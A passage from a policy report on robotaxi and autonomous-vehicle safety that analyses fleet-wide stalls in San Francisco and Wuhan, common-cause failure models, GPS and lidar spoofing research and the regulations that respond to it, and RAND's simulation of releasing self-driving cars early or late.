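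Dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a street near a burning building, and a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told companies to keep their cars away. Stalled cars also blocked city transit vehicles in seven incidents, one of which lasted 41 minutes.

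When firefighters reached the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., a third car was in the way, and they had to move it to let other crews in. That was more than two hours before the backlog Waymo describes, so a shortage of remote staff can't explain every blockage.

Waymo and the city disagree about the extent of the disruption. Waymo's representative told the regulator of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a later filing, the company mentioned two cars that first responders moved themselves, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The city believes its records miss many cases because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also concedes it can't easily separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the blackout. Emergency calls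 rose by about 40% that day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The city did not report whether the late ambulance harmed the patient.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

Wuhan police began receiving reports of stalled cars at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer cited by Reuters (2026) put the number at at least 100. The police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

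*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of the city's ring road. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about 30 minutes the car played a recording that gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. His trip took nearly two hours instead of about 20 minutes.

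The police suspected a "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a lost connection to Baidu's servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) also considered a software flaw, and suggested that the cars had then carried out a programmed "safe stop". The message about the network fits Zhu's explanation, but a crashed server and a broken mobile link would look the same from inside a car.

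| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Dark across much of the city | No failure reported |
| Mobile network | Disrupted, but Waymo does not name it as a cause | Suspected |
| Remote staff | Too few for the number of requests | Some passengers could not reach them |
| Company servers | No failure reported | Suspected |
| Official cause | None beyond Waymo's own account | "System failure", never explained |

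City officials promised in April to publish their findings. By early September, Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause or the repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

### China's halt to new permits

In April, Chinese regulators stopped issuing permits for driverless vehicles and told cities to review the safety of their fleets, according to people familiar with the decision cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Without new permits, companies could not add cars, begin new trials or enter new cities. Baidu had to stop its service in Wuhan, but existing services elsewhere kept running. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reported in late May that Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide had added hundreds of cars that year and were keeping their expansion targets despite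 the pause.

The national review ended in late June, and by late July some cities were issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). The company Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. Baidu's cars reappeared in Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, passengers could book them in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Later that month, users in one of those districts still found no cars available to book.

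Freezing fleet sizes was a reasonable first response, because a larger fleet would block more roads if the fault recurred. Lifting the freeze without publishing the cause is harder to defend, because if the fault lay in a design that other companies also use, they can't check their own cars for it.

Baidu also changed its terms. Since 18 August, FintecDaily reports, passengers who book a car accept the risk of network failures, power cuts and hacking. Motorists who run into a stopped robotaxi have not agreed to these terms and get no protection from them. A draft revision of China's road safety law would make manufacturers responsible for traffic violations that happen while the automated system is on, unless they could prove that the system had nothing to do with the violation.

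### Why stopping can be safe for one car and dangerous for a hundred

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it can't continue safely. Ideally the car stops in a parking space or on a hard shoulder, but it may also just stop in its lane. Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the industry's standard for describing automated driving, should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, a car arguably shouldn't qualify as "level 4", the label for cars that need no human backup, if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't.

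For a single confused car, stopping usually makes sense. Traffic goes round it, and an assistant soon answers. But the danger to others depends on how many cars stop at the same time. Suppose an ambulance has to pass through 20 of a city's 10,000 blocks, and each stalled car blocks one of the 10,000 at random. A single car has a 0.2% chance of being on the route. With 100 cars, the chance that at least one is in the way is

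1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ = 18%.

If a fleet of 1,000 stopped, the figure would be 86%. The ambulance would also have more trouble getting around the first blocked street, because the next one might be blocked too.

The amount of help available does not grow with the number of stalled cars either. Koopman makes this point in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, where he calls the blackout an "operational management failure". Programmers often tell a car to stop and request support when it is uncertain, which works only while few other cars are requesting it.

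### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s to estimate common-cause failures in backup equipment such as pumps. It assumes that a share β of each unit's failures comes from causes that strike all the units together, while the rest happen independently. If each of two units is out of action with probability p, the chance that both are out is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

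Suppose a robotaxi can use two mobile networks, and each is down 0.1% of the time. If they fail independently, the car has no connection for about 32 seconds a year. But a power cut can disable both networks' masts. If such shared causes account for 10% of each network's failures, β is 0.1 and the car has no connection for about 53 minutes a year, about 100 times as long. Nearly all of that time comes from the shared causes, so making the networks more reliable in other ways would hardly help.

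The same model applies to a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars run around the clock, and each gets stuck once in 1,000 hours for half an hour. If they fail independently, the average number of cars stuck at any moment is about 0.5, and the chance that 100 are stuck at once is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰. An engineer who assumed independence would conclude that the Wuhan stoppage could never happen. When failures share a cause, the whole fleet stops at β times the failure rate of a single car.

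| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Average time between fleet-wide stops |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 114 years |
| 1% | 11 years |
| 10% | 14 months |

In every row, each car gets stuck once in 1,000 hours. A company could therefore report the same reliability per car whether its whole fleet stopped once a century or nearly every year. In this model, adding cars does not make fleet-wide stops more frequent, but it leaves more cars stuck in the road each time.

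The model assumes that a shared cause stops every unit, but many of Waymo's cars kept moving through the blackout. It fits a server failure better than San Francisco's backlog, in which most cars worked as designed but ran short of a shared resource. β is also difficult to estimate for robotaxis. Engineers can estimate it for pumps using decades of failure records from many power stations, but no comparable records exist for robotaxis.

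### Missing from crashes per mile

Neither Waymo nor the city reported a crash during the blackout in their filings, so the 1,593 stops add nothing to the company's crash rate. The Wuhan stoppage would also have little effect on Baidu's crash rate. Baidu reports more than 240 million kilometres (about 149 million miles) of fully driverless travel, so even if other vehicles had hit ten of the stopped cars, those collisions would add only about 0.07 crashes per million miles. If a patient died because a robotaxi had blocked an ambulance, the death would not count as a crash.

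Regulators could track such failures by recording the largest number of cars blocking a road at once and how long they delayed emergency vehicles. California already requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo normally treats its figures as confidential and released the December total voluntarily. San Francisco wants the time and place of each stop, which would show whether the cars tend to block the same fire stations or bus routes.

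### What human drivers do in a blackout

Human drivers faced the same dark traffic signals on 20 December, and police had to direct traffic at some intersections. Nobody has published how often human drivers crashed or blocked an intersection that evening. Waymo's cars may well have crossed the 7,000 dark signals more safely than people would have. If so, the robotaxis would look safer than human drivers in a comparison at each intersection, even though they blocked an ambulance.

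Human drivers differ from robotaxis at the level of the fleet. If 829 taxi drivers had been on the same streets, some would have hesitated or made mistakes, but none would have had to wait for overworked office staff to answer. A firefighter can also tell a taxi driver to move. To move a Waymo, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through a speaker on the car, and if that fails, ask for permission to drive it away themselves.

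Human drivers also have common-cause failures. During the Palisades fire in Los Angeles in January 2025, residents trapped in traffic fled on foot, and a bulldozer had to push their abandoned cars aside for fire engines. The blackout also forced San Francisco's light rail and the regional BART trains to cut back service. But a train that loses power blocks only its own track, and cities have long planned for that. A comparative baseline for robotaxis should therefore include how the human-driven system performs in an emergency, as well as its crash rate on ordinary days.

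### The earthquake case

Supporters of robotaxis can reply that both events caused delay and annoyance but no known injuries. Two events are too few to be reassuring. Even if 78% of fleet-wide stoppages led to a death, there would be a 5% chance of two in a row without a death. The conditions were also mild. San Francisco's streets were intact, and Waymo could still contact its cars and call them back.

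An earthquake could remove both advantages. Koopman called the blackout "a preview of what will happen when there's an earthquake". The city cites its history of great fires since the 1906 earthquake, and expects gas leaks and broken roads to leave fewer routes for ambulances and evacuation. Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, says the blackout was not unusual, since "California loses power all the time".

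The critics are right about the danger, but they have not shown how large it is. If an earthquake led to 500 urgent ambulance calls, stalled robotaxis delayed one ambulance in ten by 40 minutes, and one in ten of the delayed patients died as a result, there would be five deaths. Based on Waymo's own figures, its cars have had about 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same miles. An earthquake like this every few decades would be a poor reason to ban the cars, but the company should have to plan for one because it could probably prevent most of the five deaths at little cost.

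Waymo's fixes mainly address the most recent emergency. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals surge, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request help less often. But if an earthquake disables the mobile network before the cars receive that update, they may all start requesting confirmation again, with nobody able to answer. The fix also removes some of the human checks that Waymo added out of caution, so it may reduce the number of blocked junctions but slightly increase the risk of a wrong decision at a junction.

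Since then, Waymo's cars have got stuck in San Francisco for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, dozens were caught in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. In November, Waymo paused service after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

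California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the other state regulator, adopted broader rules in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone electronically, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Companies must also report immobilised cars, and the department can limit fleet size. The 30-second rule addresses the long waits on Waymo's hotline. The two-minute rule, like Waymo's blackout mark, works only while the cars can receive messages.

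A state law, SB 1246, followed in September (GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026). It requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold an American licence (Senator Dave Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). The licence requirement would not have shortened the queue in December, which formed because there were too few staff.

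San Francisco had asked the state to make companies write emergency plans, rehearse them with the city and update them as their fleets grow. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), the first decision proposed in its current review, covers matters such as permits and airports but not emergency planning. The review remains open. Koopman goes further than the city in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), where he says regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. He has also proposed mock disasters at Waymo's test sites, with city officials present. A useful drill would cut the cars' connection without warning and count how many get out of the traffic lane by themselves.

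## False satellite and sensor signals

Waymo's cars in San Francisco stopped because their software had low confidence. Spoofing, or feeding a system false signals that it treats as real, can lead software to wrong conclusions with high confidence. Unlike a power cut, spoofing is usually deliberate, so the attacker can choose when it starts.

### Spoofing, jamming and random faults

Jamming drowns out a satellite signal with noise, so the receiver loses its position, and the crew or the software can usually tell. Spoofing feeds the receiver imitation signals, so it seems to work normally but calculates the wrong position or time. Civilian GPS signals can be imitated because they typically have no encryption or authentication, according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026).

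A random fault, such as a broken antenna, can happen at any point in a voyage. If a ship spends 1% of the voyage in narrow channels where a false position would run it aground, only about one random fault in a hundred would occur there. An attacker can wait until the ship is in a channel, so the same number of false positions could cause a hundred times as many groundings.

| Vehicle | Signals that outsiders can imitate or block | Possible cross-checks |
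|---|---|---|
| Ship | Satellite position, broadcasts from other ships, link to shore | Radar, depth soundings, landmarks |
| Aircraft | Satellite position, broadcasts from other aircraft | Inertial sensors, radio beacons on the ground |
| Small drone | Satellite position, control link | Camera, barometer, inertial sensors |
| Car | Lidar, camera and radar data, satellite position, mobile link | The other sensors, wheel speed |

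One false signal can mislead many people. Large ships must carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their position. The transponder gets that position from the satellite receiver, so a spoofed ship also appears in the wrong place to nearby ships and to staff on shore. If the ship has no crew, those staff may be the only people monitoring it. *Guidelines for Cyber Risk Management in Autonomous Shipping* (2026), from the Singapore university SUTD, points out that the shore centre also gives hackers another way in.

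### A drone and a yacht

In 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas carried out what UT Austin's *spoofing a superyacht at sea* (2013) calls the first public capture of a GPS-guided drone. They fooled a hovering drone's autopilot into diving towards the ground, according to The Daily Texan's *UT researchers hack yacht’s GPS system* (2013).

The master of the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 213-foot yacht, heard Humphreys present the research and invited the team aboard. In June 2013, about 30 miles off Italy, they sent the yacht hundreds of yards off course with false GPS signals. Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* reports that no alarm sounded and the monitors on board showed no sign of the change. Humphreys said he had not known how hard such an attack would be to detect. Because the team worked from the yacht with the master's consent, the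 test doesn't show how easily a stranger could have done the same.

### Ships and aircraft in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah and stayed there for more than five weeks. Raymaker and her colleagues at Georgia Tech attribute the grounding to GPS spoofing. They found the same pattern of false positions at the same location in data from January.

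The team searched AIS records from more than 367,000 vessels, collected between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and jumps of more than 5 kilometres from a ship's predicted path. They counted an episode when such errors made up at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour. They then looked for places where many ships had these errors at once, because a faulty transponder affects only one ship. They found 31 persistent hotspots, including one in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war. At least 22 of the 31 had strong evidence of spoofing.

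The records contained over 17,000 episodes lasting 31,000 hours in total. If every vessel had been under way for the whole ten weeks, the episodes would account for about one hour in 20,000. This average is of little use to a shipowner, because the risk is much lower for ships that avoid the hotspots and much higher for ships that regularly pass through them.

The search also can't detect a careful attack. The yacht in 2013 was hundreds of yards off course, far less than the 5-kilometre threshold, and it moved at a plausible speed. The researchers chose a high threshold to avoid false alarms from ordinary errors, which is reasonable for mapping interference across regions. But the best available count of spoofing at sea therefore leaves out the kind an attacker would probably use against a particular ship.

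Interference also occurs outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes radio calls from seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach late on 29 January 2026.

False satellite signals also affect aircraft. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day that August. In June 2025, EASA and the airline association IATA reported that losses of GPS signals had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Individual cases can be hard to confirm. On 31 August 2025, an aircraft carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, landed safely in Bulgaria. The Commission said that jamming had cut off the aircraft's GPS, but the tracking service Flightradar24 said that data from its transponder showed good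 signal quality throughout the flight.

### False lidar data

Self-driving cars depend more on their own sensors than on satellites. Many use lidar, which measures distances by timing laser pulses. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) made a car's lidar detect phantom obstacles and miss real ones, using materials that cost about $60 and without access to the car's software. Their experimental car braked hard for the phantom obstacles.

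The car ran Autoware, the open-source system that crashed about 1,000 times as often as human drivers in the Mcity simulation. The experiment can't show whether a commercial robotaxi with better software and more sensors would be fooled in the same way.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on vehicles that work out where they are by matching each lidar scan with earlier ones. Older attacks on this method often failed in cities, where there are many real objects to match, but the new one succeeded there far more often.

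Driver-assistance cameras in cars on sale have also failed such tests. In 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University got a Tesla Model X to treat images as real obstacles.

| Case | What was deceived | Already in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, 2012 | Autopilot | No, a demonstration |
| *White Rose of Drachs*, 2013 | The yacht's own navigation equipment | Yes |
| Tesla, 2020 | Driver-assistance cameras | Yes |
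| *MSC Antonia*, 2025 | The ship's satellite navigation | Yes |
| Autoware car, 2025 | Lidar and driving software | No, an experimental car |
| Lidar positioning, 2026 | Positioning software | No, a research experiment |

Every system in the table already in ordinary use had a person in charge. The evidence about vehicles with nobody in charge comes from experiments.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide

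Current human performance is a poor baseline for this risk. The American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles includes practically no deaths from deliberately falsified sensor data, because an attacker gains little from fooling one motorist, not because human drivers resist deception especially well. A trick that works on one robotaxi, however, may work on every car with the same sensors. A fleet's own clean record is also weak evidence, because perhaps nobody has tried to attack it yet.

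The expected loss from one kind of attack is

chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × loss if it succeeds.

Engineers can treat the chance of a random fault as a property of the equipment, but the chance that an attacker will try to send false signals depends on what the attacker expects to gain, which changes with the size of the fleet and the quality of its defences.

Suppose a criminal could demand $1,000 for each car disabled, an attack would cost $1 million to prepare, and it would work half the time. For a fleet of N cars, the attack is worth trying when

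0.5 × $1,000 × N > $1,000,000, so N > 2,000.

A fleet of 1,000 cars could operate for years without an attack. Once it grew past 2,000, it would be worth attacking, even though no car had become less secure. If better defences cut an attack's chance of success to 5%, the fleet would not be worth attacking until it had 20,000 cars.

The same effect changes the expected number of deaths. In this example, a successful attack kills 100 people.

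| Defence | Chance of an attempt per year | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Strong, same number of attempts | 20% | 5% | 1 |
| Strong, most attackers deterred | 4% | 5% | 0.2 |

A company with the strong defence would see one attempt in 25 years on average, and might conclude that it was paying for protection it didn't need. If it went back to the weak defence, attackers would return and deaths would rise from 0.2 a year to 10. The company would expect only 2 a year if it assumed that the chance of an attempt would stay at 4% a year.

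Deterrence has limits. Interference hotspots at sea largely match regional conflicts and sanctions, and a ship passing through one may not be the intended target. Its own defences then have almost no effect on whether the interference happens. Attackers who want money may move to a fleet with weaker protection, so total harm may fall by less than the reduction one company records.

A regulator can assume that someone will attempt an attack, which avoids having to guess the attacker's plans. In the earlier worked example, an automated fleet broke even with human drivers if the yearly chance of a disaster with 1,000 deaths was 4.8%. If only an attack could cause that disaster, and somebody tried once a year, the fleet would do better than human drivers as long as each attempt had less than a 4.8% chance of success. With five attempts a year, the limit would be about a 1% chance of success per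 attempt.

The chance of success is also easier to test. Showing that fewer than 4.8% of attacks succeed requires about 61 realistic trial attacks, all of which fail. A team of testers could finish those in weeks, rather than waiting for 61 years to pass without a disaster. But the result covers only the methods the testers tried, and a real attacker will look for one they missed.

### Car rules: how feasible is the attack?

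Car makers already follow rules that don't depend on predicting how often attacks will happen. UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types. Manufacturers must show that they can identify, assess and manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. An annex lists threats to consider, including false satellite-navigation messages, and requires vehicles to verify that the messages they receive are authentic. The regulation does not prescribe a method for calculating the risk, and many manufacturers use the industry standard ISO/SAE 21434.

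Under that standard, a car maker can assess the risk of an attack before one has happened. Analysts rate the attack's feasibility from very low to high. In one method, they base this rating on how much time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment the attacker would need, and how long the opportunity lasts. They then combine the rating with the possible harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

The feasibility rating leaves out motive, so an easy attack that nobody would profit from gets the same rating as an easy one that could stop a whole fleet for ransom. The standard's scale for physical harm measures how badly a person could be hurt, not how many people could be, so a flaw could get the same risk value in a fleet of ten cars and in one of 100,000. A regulator who cares about the largest possible loss has to consider fleet size separately. The ratings also need regular review, since an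 attack becomes more feasible when someone publishes a cheaper way to do it.

Britain's draft safety principles leave cyber resilience to other rules, on which the Department for Transport set out its early thinking in a call for evidence, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*. The separation makes sense for approving a vehicle, because watching a car drive well on genuine signals doesn't show an examiner how it handles false ones. It would make less sense in the annual reports on whether self-driving vehicles have made the roads safer, since deaths caused by attacks are also road deaths.

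### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The code has applied since 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*.

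The code uses a comparative baseline, under which autonomous ships should reach the level of safety and security "expected of a conventional ship". This standard is questionable for spoofing, because the *MSC Antonia* was a conventional ship. If "expected" refers to what conventional ships achieve today, an autonomous ship could be just as easy to mislead and still meet the baseline.

The code's detailed provisions ask for more than that:

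- The risk assessment should cover cyber incidents, as well as foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once.
- Protection should consist mainly of independent layers, with more of them where the risk is higher.
- Tests should include incorrect and unexpected inputs.
- A ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for should enter a planned fallback state that avoids harm to people and other ships.
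- Data sent between the ship and its remote operations centre should come from authenticated sources.

The code never mentions spoofing, jamming or satellite positioning. Its authentication rule covers the link to shore but not signals from satellites. The fallback state helps only if something on board reveals the problem, and a spoofed ship's systems may show it where it should be. An authority could use the provisions on independent layers and incorrect inputs to demand a test with false satellite positions, but the code doesn't require it to.

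While the code was still a draft, Canada, Indonesia and Japan argued in the IMO's *Proposed amendments to chapter 22* (2025) that autonomous ships need stronger cybersecurity than crewed ships to be comparably safe. Autonomous ships carry fewer people, or none, and depend more on networked systems. This is the better way to read a comparative baseline because it compares the ships' safety rather than the amount of protective equipment they carry. EU countries and the European Commission have since proposed a separate maritime cyber code, also voluntary, in a paper published by the Council of the EU.

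### People are deceived too

Human operators are vulnerable too. The *MSC Antonia* and the yacht both had crews. In September 2026, the US Coast Guard and the FBI boarded two conventional ships bound for the United States after apparent cyberattacks, according to *Two US-bound ships hacked* (2026) by RNTF, an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS. Attackers can also target a person's eyes. American pilots reported 12,840 laser strikes in 2024.

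RoboticLab's *Safety*, a robotics course page, notes that a pilot who loses satellite navigation can take over and fly by sight, which may be difficult for an autonomous system. With a false signal, people have this advantage only if they suspect that something is wrong. In INTERTANKO's *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025), a guide from the tanker owners' association, a ship manager concedes that the industry has relied too much on satellite positioning.

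Researchers could test whether human crews or autonomous navigation systems are easier to deceive by presenting both with the same false positions in a ship simulator and counting the groundings. They can't learn this from past accidents. The results would give regulators a comparative baseline for the chance that an attack succeeds, even if they don't know how often attacks happen.

### What independent sensors and cross-checks achieve

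A false position is easier to detect if the vehicle has another way to estimate where it is. Nagata and colleagues compared lidar positions with those from inertial sensors, which track a vehicle's movement without any outside signal. The comparison detected their own attack and reduced the position drift it caused.

Inertial sensors build up errors over time, and those in an airliner may drift by a nautical mile or two per hour. They would quickly expose a false position jump of tens of kilometres, but after an hour at sea, a sensor of that quality could not show whether a ship was a few hundred yards off course. Near the coast, where an error of that size matters most, radar and depth soundings can provide a tighter check.

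Adding sensors doesn't help if the software relies too heavily on one of them. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, traces how false lidar data can hide an obstacle and lead to a collision. One condition is that lidar outweighs the other sensors when the software combines their data, so even a clear camera image of the obstacle may make no difference. Aircraft have a similar weakness when several systems depend on the same satellite position. Spoofing has set off false warnings that the ground is close, and pilots who hear many of these may hesitate when a warning is real.

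False alarms are a problem for any cross-check. Suppose a car's check raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, and real attacks occur once in a million hours. Even if the check catches every attack, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm makes the car stop, a fleet of 10,000 cars driving ten hours a day will make ten needless stops a day. An attacker who can't cause a crash could also set off the alarms to block the streets. Stopped cars have already done this by accident in San Francisco and Wuhan. When sensors disagree, it is better for the car to slow down, ignore the suspect signal and use the others to reach a safe place, if they are good enough to drive on.

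Since July 2025, civilian receivers that support authentication have been able to verify navigation messages from Europe's Galileo satellites. Authentication can't restore a jammed signal, so ships also need a backup that doesn't come from satellites. The British government wants the IMO to approve eLoran, a system of powerful radio transmitters on land, for use in ships' navigation equipment, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026).

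## RAND's simulation of releasing self-driving cars early or late

Most safety improvements, including backups against false signals, take years to build, and in the meantime regulators must decide whether self-driving cars may carry passengers. *The Enemy of Good*, a November 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves for the non-profit research organisation RAND, estimates how many American lives depend on that decision. It compares a policy that allows sales once the cars' death rate is 10% below the average human driver's with stricter policies that require it to be 75% or 90% below.

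Self-driving cars were still prototypes in 2017, so the study explores possible futures. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that their model doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. The user supplies those assumptions, and the model estimates yearly deaths with and without the cars. It needs the following inputs:

- how much Americans will drive, and whether self-driving cars make them drive more
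- how the safety of ordinary cars changes
- when self-driving cars go on sale, how fast they spread and how much of the traffic they take over
- how safe they are at first, and how quickly they improve
- whether cars already on the road can receive the improvements

The researchers ran 500 scenarios. Over 30 years, early release saved more lives under every combination of conditions, in many cases more than half a million. Over 15 years, it saved more lives in nearly all of them, but the size of the benefit is less clear. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) puts it at thousands of lives, but quotes a passage from the study that says hundreds of thousands. About 37,000 people a year were dying on American roads, or some 550,000 in 15 years, so the higher figure would require self-driving cars to make up much of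 the traffic almost at once.

### Where the half-million lives come from

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In the first, cars 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of American miles by 2060. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of miles by 2070. The first scenario saves 1.1 million lives by 2070 and the second 580,000. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said this did not influence the study.

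A simplified version of the model shows which assumptions matter most. In any year,

lives saved = deaths without the cars × the cars' share of miles × the cut in the death rate.

If the number of deaths that would occur without the cars stays constant and the cars' share rises in a straight line to 80%, early release saves 1.9 times as many lives as late release, the same ratio as in RAND's two scenarios. The last three rows of the table use this simplified version, scaled to RAND's 1.1 million.

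| Year of release | Safety compared with human drivers | Years to reach 80% of miles | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% safer, 90% by 2035 | 40 | 1.1 million |
| 2040 | 90% safer | 30 | 580,000 |
| 2020 | 10% safer, never improves | 40 | 130,000 |
| 2035 | 90% safer | 30 | 750,000 |
| 2030 | 90% safer | 15 | 1.2 million |

Only about 7% of the lives that early release saves are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Early release helps mainly because many cars are already on the road by the time they are nearly perfect. If the cars never improved, early release would do much worse than waiting until 2040. Waiting also does better in the last row, where nearly perfect cars arrive within ten years and people adopt them quickly.

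Kalra and Groves found no case in which waiting saved more lives than early release in the long term. At best, waiting led to about as many deaths, and only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which the researchers considered implausible.

### The forecast and the record since

Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" (Mozes, *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, 2017). That was fair, because both adoption and safety have since differed greatly from RAND's first scenario.

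Adoption has been far slower than in RAND's first scenario. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Dimauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). Its cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), which is about 0.006% of American driving. In the simplified version of RAND's scenario, self-driving cars would already account for about 12%. New products usually spread slowly at first, but that can't explain a 2,000-fold gap.

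Safety has improved faster than in that scenario, at least at Waymo. If the scenario's cars improved by the same amount each year, they would have been about 45% safer than human drivers by mid-2026, when Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Waymo's cars achieved this while making up a tiny share of traffic, so the condition that Kalra and Groves thought implausible, rapid improvement without widespread use, describes Waymo better than their first scenario does. But Waymo's record comes from five cities with mild winters, so it doesn't disprove Groves's warning that cars might take a very long time to become many times safer than people in all possible conditions.

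Other forecasts of the benefits also depend on adoption. Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* predicts significant safety gains only when self-driving cars are common and affordable, probably in the 2040s to 2060s. A more recent study in *JAMA Surgery*, summarised in Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*, estimates that the cars could prevent between 67,000 and just over a million injuries in the United States in a decade. The lower figure assumes they cover 1% of all miles, which would take about 660,000 cars at Waymo's present mileage per car.

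### Two opportunity costs

Kalra and Groves estimated how many lives an available system would have saved during the wait for a safer one. Accepting the available system also loses lives if its makers could have built a safer one. A regulator who considers only the lives lost by waiting will approve anything slightly better than human drivers, but one who considers only whether a system could be safer may never approve anything.

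Suppose a system 10% safer than human drivers is available now, and one 80% safer will be available in D years. Neither improves after its release, and each replaces all human drivers on its first day. Over ten years, they save the same number of lives when

0.10 × 10 = 0.80 × (10 − D), so D = 8.75 years.

At the 2025 level of 36,640 road deaths a year, each system would then save 36,640 lives. If the better system were only two years away, it would save about 234,000, and choosing the early system instead would lead to nearly 200,000 more deaths. A longer period favours waiting even more, with a break-even delay of about 26 years over a 30-year period.

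This calculation assumes that the regulator must choose one system for the whole period. If the better system can replace the early one as soon as it is ready, early release always saves more lives than waiting, unless it delays the better system. Suppose the better system is seven years away. Releasing the early one now prevents 10% of road deaths in each of those years, or 0.7 of a year's deaths. For each year that early release delays the better system, 10% of deaths are prevented instead of 80%, which adds back 0.7 of a year's deaths. A delay of more than one year would therefore outweigh the benefit.

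Early release could cause such a delay if buyers kept their old cars, if makers stopped improving a product that had already passed, or if a crash turned the public against the technology. RAND's model accounts for buyers keeping old cars by including whether those cars can be upgraded. Outdated cars are less of a problem with robotaxis than with privately owned cars, since a robotaxi company can update or replace its whole fleet.

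Early release could also make the better system available sooner. If use on the road makes the early system improve at a constant rate from 10% to 80% safer over ten years, it averages 45% safer over that period, and the break-even delay falls from 8.75 years to about 4.4. If the improvement takes five years, the break-even delay falls to about 2.2 years. The case for early release depends largely on whether the cars need to be in widespread use to improve.

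### Does improvement need deployment?

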